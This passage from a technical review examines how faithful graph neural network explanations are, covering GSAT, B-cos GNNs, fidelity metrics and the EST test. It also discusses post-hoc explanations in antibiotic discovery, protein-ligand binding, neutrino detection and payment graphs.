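Miao and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the expected edges above the others (AUROC). The post-hoc methods explained separately trained GINs, and GSAT used the same architecture:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.674 | 0.846 | 0.925 | 0.987 |
| MUTAG | 0.620 | 0.609 | 0.622 | 0.996 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.590 | 0.693 | 0.731 | 0.834 |
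| Spurious-Motif, weaker false clue | 0.626 | 0.695 | 0.721 | 0.785 |
| Spurious-Motif, stronger false clue | 0.589 | 0.723 | 0.667 | 0.720 |

MNIST-75sp contains handwritten digits converted to graphs of small image regions. In Spurious-Motif, a planted pattern determines which of three classes a graph belongs to, but in the training data the rest of the graph also correlates with the class. This spurious correlation is absent from the test data.

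GSAT lost almost no accuracy. It reached 96.2% on MNIST-75sp, compared with 95.7% for the ordinary GIN. On a set of molecules tested against HIV, its score for ranking active molecules above inactive ones was 0.765, compared with the GIN's 0.767. On Spurious-Motif with the weaker false clue, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 52.7%.

An ordinary GIN that is right 39.9% of the time on three classes probably relies on the false clue, so a faithful explanation of it would get a low explanation score. GSAT's higher score may therefore only mean that it is a better classifier.

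### B-cos GNNs and their exact sums

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, use no extractor at all. They replace the ordinary neurons of a GIN with neurons that compute:

```
output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign of cos(x, w)
```

Here x is the input, w is a weight vector of length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely their directions agree. With B = 1, this is a linear neuron without a bias. A higher B shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights.

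Suppose the weights on two neighbours are in the ratio 1 to 2, as in the earlier example of a single neuron, and both inputs are 1. The cosine is 0.95, and with B = 2 the output is 1.27. This equals an ordinary weighted sum in which the cosine has scaled both weights:

```
0.42 × 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.27
```

The scaled weights depend on the input, but for any given input they turn the neuron into a linear formula. Stacking layers multiplies their scaled weights together, and summing messages from neighbours keeps the result linear. The output of the whole GNN is therefore a sum with one term for every feature of every node, and a forward and a backward pass are enough to calculate them all. The method requires sum aggregation and does not score edges.

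Input times gradient attributions also add up exactly to the output in a ReLU network without biases, so this property is not unique to B-cos networks. Groß and colleagues argue that B-cos weights are more meaningful because a B-cos neuron responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights.

However, an explanation whose terms add up exactly to the output can still assign zero to an input that affects it. For example, a B-cos neuron with weights (0, 1) and B = 2 outputs 1 for the input vector (0, 1). Raising the first input to 1 lowers the output to 0.71, because the vector no longer points in the same direction as the weights. The first input's term is zero in both cases, so the second input gets credit for the entire output. The sum is correct, but it doesn't show how the first input changed the scaled weight of the second.

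Groß and colleagues compared the top-ranked nodes with the nodes in the expected pattern, keeping as many nodes as the pattern contains. The table shows the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is 1 for a perfect match:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | GSAT | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
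| MNIST-75sp | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

In Di-Halo-Benzene, the label depends on which halogen atoms are attached to a benzene ring and where. B-cos explanations took about 1 millisecond per graph, compared with about 300 for GNNExplainer. B-cos lowered accuracy more than GSAT did in Miao and colleagues' experiments. The F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a dataset of compounds tested against lung cancer cells, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on the HIV molecules, but it rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on MNIST-75sp.

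Groß and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation scores measure plausibility, and they base their claim of faithfulness on the exact sum. The comparison changes the network as well as the explanation, because GNNExplainer and integrated gradients were applied to an ordinary GIN. The explanations matched the expected pattern better as B increased, and Groß and colleagues suggest that a higher B guides the network itself towards the right pattern. If so, part of the advantage over post-hoc methods comes from explaining a different network.

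### Comparing self-explaining models with random subgraphs

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) measured faithfulness more directly in an early study, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* They tested ProtGNN, two versions of another prototype model (PIGNN), and GISST, which learns importance scores for edges and features, on two molecular and two artificial datasets. For each explanation, they calculated Fid+, Fid− and an unfaithfulness score. The unfaithfulness score measures how far the predicted probabilities shift when the model receives only the explanation. They then repeated the calculations for random subgraphs of the same size.

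The comparison excluded ProtGNN on the artificial datasets because it classified poorly there, leaving 14 combinations of model and dataset. By the reported averages, random subgraphs did at least as well as the model's own explanations in five of the 14 combinations on unfaithfulness, three on Fid− and seven on Fid+. ProtGNN's explanations on MUTAG scored 0.00 on unfaithfulness, apparently a perfect result, but random subgraphs also scored 0.00.

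Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype model's explanation may be faithful to the prototypes but become unfaithful when the software translates it into a subgraph. Their scores have the usual problem with out-of-distribution fragments, and comparing them with scores for random subgraphs of the same size only partly controls for it.

Many fidelity scores measure changes in a model's output, but a drop of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in two different models. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) addresses this with AIM, a framework that reduces each explanation to a set of nodes and records whether the predicted class changes. To test sufficiency, for example, AIM keeps the nodes in the explanation and adds each of the others with a probability of one half. Its ten measurements cover agreement with known patterns, explanations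 of single predictions and explanations of the whole model.

An ordinary GIN explained by integrated gradients did well in this comparison. The overlap between its explanations and the expected nodes was 0.51 on BA-2Motifs and 0.78 on MUTAG, compared with 0.33 and 0.65 for ProtGNN, and 0.49 and 0.80 for GKNN, a network that compares parts of the input with small learned graphs. These figures again measure plausibility. Proszewska and Siddharth also used a post-hoc method, Shapley value sampling, to extract ProtGNN's explanations, which may partly explain its low scores. ProtGNN classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly in their study but only 51% in Christiansen and colleagues', so the results also depend on how researchers set up and train the model.

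In another AIM test, which concerns faithfulness, Proszewska and Siddharth randomly altered the learned prototypes or small graphs and recalculated the explanations of individual predictions. These explanations should change if they depend on the learned concepts, but they changed little. Proszewska and Siddharth suggest that the models may not use their concepts as intended. This evidence would be weaker if the explanations were large, because even two random selections of 80% of a molecule's atoms overlap by about two thirds.

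### Signalling the answer with irrelevant nodes

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them*, describe a failure that joint training makes possible. In their example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, linked at random, plus one green and one violet node without any links. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes are in every graph, so their presence reveals nothing about the label. A self-explaining GNN can still use them:

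```
extractor:    if red ≥ blue, mark the green node
              if blue > red, mark the violet node
classifier:   if the green node is marked, answer 0
              if the violet node is marked, answer 1
```

This model is always right, and its classifier does use the explanation. But the extractor has already compared the numbers of red and blue nodes, and a user who sees only a violet node learns nothing about that comparison. Another model could swap the two colours and be just as accurate. The explanation is also stable, since it changes only when the answer does.

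Azzolin and colleagues prove that solutions of this kind are optimal for GSAT and four other self-explaining models. The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that every graph contains a separate recurring node for each class. It also assumes that the extractor marks at least one node and gives every node either the highest score or a fixed baseline score. Under these assumptions, some combination of extractor and classifier achieves the lowest possible expected loss while marking only the recurring nodes.

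For GSAT, the loss shows why. The classification loss is zero because the model is always right. If GSAT scores nodes instead of edges and r is 0.7, marking one node adds 0.36 to the sum and leaving the others at 0.7 adds nothing. In a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, marking every node that the answer depends on would add 50 times as much. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the subgraph that determines the label is an optimal choice under the information bottleneck, but they don't prove that it is the only one.

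Huang, Shirani and Luo described the same weakness in their result about the information bottleneck. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer have some protection against it because they explain a fixed network. If that network never learned to treat a violet node as a code for "1", it is unlikely to output "1" when given only that node. Joint training removes this protection because the extractor and classifier can learn such a code together.

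The theorem doesn't cover prototype models such as ProtGNN. It also doesn't cover DIR, a self-explaining model that always keeps a fixed share of the graph, or B-cos GNNs, which have no extractor. However, the neuron with weights (0, 1) shows that the sums in B-cos GNNs can also hide an influence.

### Whether training produces such explanations

Training may not find an optimal solution even if one exists, so Azzolin and colleagues first trained GSAT, DIR and a third model, SMGNN, to mark chosen irrelevant nodes as explanations. These were green and violet nodes in the colour task, background regions in images of digits, carbon or hydrogen atoms in molecules, and commas or full stops in sentences. GSAT's accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, and the explanations matched the chosen nodes closely in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This requires control over training,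 so a company selling access to its model could do it to hide the model's use of a protected attribute, such as a person's ethnicity.

In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explaining models to mark the pattern people expect while also relying on features outside it. A high score for matching a known pattern therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's explanations are faithful.

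Uninformative explanations also appeared without manipulation, in models set to favour small explanations. DIR, limited to 1% of the nodes, classified 98.0% of the colour graphs correctly, and SMGNN classified 98.9%. Both models' explanations consisted of green and violet nodes. SMGNN classified 86.8% of the digits correctly but marked background regions in them, and DIR marked punctuation and common function words in sentences.

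The failure did not occur in every case. GSAT found the digits, with an AUROC of 0.83, and SMGNN marked emotional words in the sentences. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the solution the optimiser happens to reach, and users do not control this.

One remedy proposed in research on text adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unmarked part of the input. The extractor is penalised if the second classifier succeeds, so in the colour task it would have to mark red and blue nodes. Azzolin and colleagues warn that this penalty also encourages the extractor to include redundant features and false clues. DIR has a similar component and still produced uninformative explanations.

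### What EST detects and misses

The deliberately trained models provide a test for faithfulness scores, because their explanations should all fail. Azzolin and colleagues allowed each score 50 altered graphs per explanation. A sufficiency score rejected the explanation if any alteration outside it changed the predicted class or made the prediction very uncertain. Fid+ rejected it if the class could survive the explanation's removal. The table shows the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each score rejected:

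| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| Digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| Sentences | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is Azzolin and colleagues' own score. It keeps the explanation R, adds different selections of the remaining graph, and runs the whole model, including the extractor, on each result. The score is the largest change in the output:

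```
EST(R, G) = largest difference between the outputs for G and G′,
            over all graphs G′ that contain R and lie within G
```

Suppose a graph has 30 red and 20 blue nodes, so the model marks the green node as its explanation and answers 0. Fid− keeps only the green node. The red and blue counts are then both zero, so the answer is still 0 and the explanation passes. Robust Fid− deletes random edges, which leaves both counts unchanged, so the explanation passes again. EST can use a graph with 10 red and 15 blue nodes, where the answer changes to 1.

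Some other scores matched EST on particular tasks. A sufficiency score that replaces the unmarked part of the graph with a piece of another graph rejected 99% of GSAT's explanations on molecules, but only 3% of them on the colour task.

EST still missed about half of the uninformative explanations on the colour task, probably because random selections rarely reverse a large majority. If each red or blue node has a 50% chance of staying, a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes ends up with more blue than red in about 6% of samples, so 50 samples would include at least one such case 95% of the time. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance is less than one in a billion per sample. Raising the number of samples increased the share of uninformative explanations that EST rejected to about 65%.

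EST also can't detect an explanation that includes too much. In ordinary training, GSAT marked entire sentences, and EST rejected none of these explanations because there was nothing left to change. Conversely, EST may reject a faithful explanation because an altered graph is out-of-distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider approving a misleading explanation worse. The risk is small on the colour task, where removing nodes leaves another ordinary colour graph, but greater for molecules.

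Joint training removes the mismatch between a finished network and an explainer fitted to it later, because the classifier predicts from what the extractor selects. But the extractor reads the whole graph, so it may work out the answer itself and pass on a selection that only encodes it. The selection would then not show what the prediction was based on. To find out why the extractor chose a particular node, a user would again need a post-hoc method, because the extractor is itself an ordinary GNN.

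## Post-hoc explanations in scientific work

Scientists who want to learn about nature from a GNN need both a faithful explanation and a network that has learned something true about the molecules or particles in its data. Laboratory experiments usually test only the second.

### A new class of antibiotics

The best-known success is a search for compounds that stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can cause abscesses and sepsis. Wong and Collins (2023), in *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, summarise how their team did it:

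1. Test 39,312 compounds on the bacterium and on three types of human cell.
2. Train GNNs on the results and predict the activity of 12,076,365 other compounds.
3. Keep the 3,646 that combine high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity with a novel structure and favourable medicinal chemistry.
4. For 380 of these, find a "rationale", a piece of the molecule that accounts for a large part of its score.
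5. Test this group in the laboratory and follow up one promising rationale, which two of the compounds share.

The explainer in step 4 repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and runs the GNN on what remains, much as SubgraphX does. Both compounds worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many drugs, and one reduced MRSA infections in two mouse models.

These tests confirm that the two compounds are antibiotics, and they support the idea that the shared substructure marks a class of active compounds. They don't show that the GNN relied on that substructure, because the molecules would have killed the same bacteria even if the search had highlighted the wrong part of both.

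A high score for the fragment in the search shows that the fragment is sufficient for the GNN's prediction. To check whether it is also necessary, chemists could replace the fragment in one of the compounds and rerun the GNN on the altered molecule to see whether the GNN's prediction depends on the fragment. They could then make that molecule and test it on bacteria to see whether the antibiotic activity depends on the fragment too.

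It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed to the discovery. Collins's laboratory had already used GNNs to discover another antibacterial compound, halicin, without rationales. Lynn Silver, an outside expert quoted by Wong and Collins, thinks the new system may well improve the odds over random screening, but she is judging the whole system. Measuring what the rationales added would require a comparison with compounds chosen by their scores alone.

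The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes the project as a step from black-box to explainable discovery and says the halicin work lacked a mechanistic explanation. But Wong and Collins call their own models "mechanism agnostic". The two compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, and a highlighted piece of a molecule contains no information about membranes.

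### Binding strength and memorised ligands

An explainer can also expose bad reasoning. Drug designers train GNNs to predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. The graph contains the ligand's atoms, nearby protein atoms and edges for the contacts between them. A network that has learned how binding works should depend heavily on those contacts.

In 2023, Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath calculated Shapley values for the edges in protein-ligand interaction graphs. The scores suggested that the GNNs relied more on ligands remembered from training than on contacts with the protein. However, two of the networks tended to learn more interactions as the potency of the compounds rose, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Research Sheds Light on How AI Predicts Compound Potency in Drug Development*.

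This is a claim about the networks, so a binding experiment could not confirm it. The best supporting evidence comes from removing the protein from the input. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* tested GEMS, a family of graph models trained on PDBbind, the standard collection of protein–ligand structures. When trained on ligands alone, GEMS had a typical error of 1.42 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 27 in binding strength, on a common test set of 285 complexes. It was still more accurate than several published deep-learning models and the scoring function of AutoDock Vina, a widely used docking program.

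Overlap between training and test data helps explain how this is possible. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* notes that all the proteins and about 30% of the ligands in PDBbind's core test set are also represented in the training set. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that when researchers separate similar complexes more strictly, the correlation between predicted and measured binding falls by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models. *On Machine Learning Approaches for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction* (2024) concludes that models given only ligand features tend to learn biases in the training data, and points to evidence that adding artificial training examples reduces the problem.

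These results show that a network can do well on the usual tests without using contacts. They don't show that a network trained with the protein ignores it, because the ligand-only model is a different network. The Shapley values provide more direct evidence, since they describe the networks that did receive the protein. Their weakness is that the calculation removes edges and may produce graphs unlike the training data.

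A more direct test would keep the trained network fixed and move the ligand to a wrong position. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* describes such decoys as a way to make networks learn interactions during training. They would also test a trained network, because if its prediction stays the same when the contacts are wrong, the network isn't using those contacts.

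Edge scores also cannot show that the network has "memorised" ligands. High scores on the ligand's bonds could mean that the network recalls that particular ligand, or that it has learned a general rule, such as that larger ligands bind more strongly. Comparing the network's accuracy on ligands in the training data with its accuracy on ligands not in it could help to distinguish the two.

### NuGraph2 and edges without physical meaning

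Physicists had less success explaining a GNN called NuGraph2, which sorts signals from neutrino detectors. When a charged particle crosses liquid argon, it leaves a trail of energy deposits, or "hits", which the detector records in three two-dimensional views. Each hit is a node, and NuGraph2 predicts what kind of particle caused it with about 95% accuracy. A geometric procedure creates the edges by joining nearby hits into triangles. These edges help the network pass information between nodes but don't represent physical connections.

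Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025), in *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, asked why the network sometimes misclassified an entire particle track. They extended GNNExplainer to fit six masks at once, two per view, with one for the edges within the view and one for its links to a shared layer of three-dimensional points. They also made versions that explained only one type of particle, only the correct predictions or only the errors, and tried them on 16 events that the network had handled especially badly.

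For one misclassified track, all eight versions had a Fid+ and a Fid− of about 0.95. The Fid+ is excellent, but the Fid− is very poor, because keeping only the explanation destroyed the prediction. The edge scores were nearly uniform. Voetberg and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not concise and gave no useful insight into the error. They suspect that the graph has so many redundant edges that no small set stands out.

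They tested this by pruning edges from the best-connected nodes. Limiting each node to 20 edges made no significant difference to performance, and a limit of 12 caused a very small decline. But the limit of 12 removed only about 13% of the edges in most graphs, and randomly dropping or rewiring edges hurt performance more. Some edges are clearly redundant, but the test doesn't show that most are.

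Redundancy also doesn't explain the high Fid+, because if other edges could replace the ones in the explanation, removing it should barely change the output. Another possible reason is a nearly uniform mask. If every edge has a mask value near 0.5, keeping the explanation and removing it both roughly halve every message. The two scores would be similar, and both would be high if weakening the messages degrades the network's output. It would then be hard to tell from the scores which edges mattered in the original graph.

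Voetberg and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the node vectors after each round of message passing. If a probe can identify tracks after two rounds, the vectors contain the necessary information by then. The probes for track-like particles stopped improving at about that point, while Michel electrons, the rarest class, remained harder to recognise. This helps locate where the network has trouble, although the final classifier may not use all the information in a vector.

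The analyses did not always agree. Clusters of node vectors became less distinct after the first round of message passing, which Voetberg and colleagues took as a sign that a hit's immediate neighbours are not useful for classifying it. But they concluded from the probes that the relevant information is mostly local. The cluster scores are the weaker evidence, since none exceeded 0.013 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation, even though the network classifies most hits correctly.

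### Payments without a direction

The direction of payments between accounts is often lost before the explainer runs. Many GNNs, including the standard GCN, were designed for undirected graphs, so researchers often add a reverse edge for every edge before training. A chain of three payments has eight possible combinations of directions, and all eight become the same undirected chain.

Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, prove that this can only reduce how informative the best explanation is:

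```
max over directed subgraphs of I( Y; G_S )  ≥  max over undirected subgraphs of I( Y; G_S )
```

Here I is mutual information, and both subgraphs have the same size limit. The proof uses the fact that the directed subgraph determines the undirected one, but not the reverse.

Sun and colleagues use Y for both the true label and the network's output, and the conclusion depends on which one is meant. Edge direction may help to predict the label, but it cannot affect the output of a network trained on undirected graphs, so an explanation without arrows describes that network correctly. If an investigator looked up the directions and added them to the explanation, the arrows would wrongly suggest that the network had used them.

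To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues compared GCNs trained on undirected graphs with GCNs that preserve direction. In their DiLink datasets, one-way or two-way edges connect two random graphs, so direction matters. The table shows each explainer's AUROC for ranking the expected edges.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, undirected | GNNExplainer, directed | PGExplainer, undirected | PGExplainer, directed |
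|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| DiLink-Motif | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.769 | 0.895 |

Preserving direction helped a great deal on the DiLink datasets and made little difference where direction is irrelevant. The explainers were the same, so the improvement probably came from networks that had learned something closer to the true pattern, rather than from more faithful explanations.

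The results on citation and shopping networks are harder to interpret. The characterization score, which combines Fid+ and Fid−, rose in all ten comparisons. Yet for PGExplainer on two Amazon datasets, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.70 and 0.72 even though Fid+ did not improve and Fid− got worse, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Fid+ is also defined unusually, as the probability on the explanation minus the probability on the whole graph. Under that definition, a reported value of 0.989 would mean that the network gave its own prediction almost no probability on the whole graph, so the experiments probably used the ordinary definition.

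### From the model to the phenomenon

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use three cases to argue that an accurate network and a perfectly faithful explanation of it still don't justify a claim about how the phenomenon being studied works. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the process inside the model matches the one in nature.

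In one study, image networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output much more than swapping random patches did, so the maps had correctly identified a feature the networks used. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps did not distinguish the markers from real signs of disease, so researchers needed to know what radiologists look for to tell them apart.

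The second case is a spurious feature that predicts the label perfectly in all the available data. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, a network that relies on position will make the same predictions in every hospital as one that relies on signs of disease, so no accuracy test can tell them apart. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but researchers would have to create or look for such a case, which they would do only if they already suspected that position was the spurious feature.

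In the third case, there are no false clues. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input but compute the answer through different internal steps. The two ReLU networks that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used to criticize LRP are a small example, because they always give the same output but subtract the 1 at different points. At most one of the two models can match the steps in nature. A scientist with the matching model would believe something true, but only by luck, because the other model would look just as accurate and its explanations just as faithful.

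This last case is convincing for claims about internal mechanisms, but less so for claims about which inputs matter. Oh and Jin count counterfactual relations as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a network were right about every possible molecule, it would also be right about a mutagenic molecule with its nitro group removed. A faithful explanation that the prediction depends on the nitro group would then be true of mutagenicity as well. This reasoning doesn't work for X-rays, because changing an image doesn't change whether the patient is ill.

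No network has been checked on every molecule, so the second case is more serious for chemistry. The antibiotics team measured 39,312 compounds and made predictions for 12 million. Among the measured compounds, a substructure could be associated with activity only because it often occurs alongside the part that kills bacteria.

One reply is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can represent only the right kind of process. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe the phenomenon at the level of detail the modeller specified. But that knowledge came from the modeller, not from the explanation. In finer detail, the model can still work differently from nature.

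Oh and Jin accept a more modest use, in which explanations suggest hypotheses that scientists then compare with existing theory or test by experiment. The antibiotics project used its rationales this way, and the GNN-VIEW team also treated the weather tool's explanation of rainfall forecasts as a hypothesis. On molecular benchmarks with known rules, the rule already provides the outside knowledge needed to check an explanation. Oh and Jin's argument doesn't undermine the protein–ligand study's main finding, which is about what the networks learned, not how binding works.

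*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more favourable, but it addresses a different objection, that post-hoc explanations are only approximations. It argues that scientific models are useful even though they simplify the world, so an explanation can simplify a network and still provide insight. This requires users to know where the simplification is inaccurate, which a highlighted subgraph does not show.

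### Explanations in the hands of experts

None of these projects compared scientists who had explanations with scientists who did not. In the NuGraph2 study, the physicists who adapted GNNExplainer also judged its results. They could reject them partly because the edge scores were nearly uniform, which made them obviously unhelpful. A clear but wrong explanation would have been harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues warn that explanations without direction could mislead fraud investigators, but their experiments involved no investigators.

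The antibiotics project suggests a practical way to run such a comparison. Researchers could give several groups of chemists the same high-scoring compounds and ask which ones to test. One group would see the GNN's rationales, another would see random fragments of the same size, and a third would see only the scores. Laboratory tests would then show which group chose best. The random fragments serve as a control, because chemists may become more confident when they see any highlighted structure, even one unrelated to the prediction.
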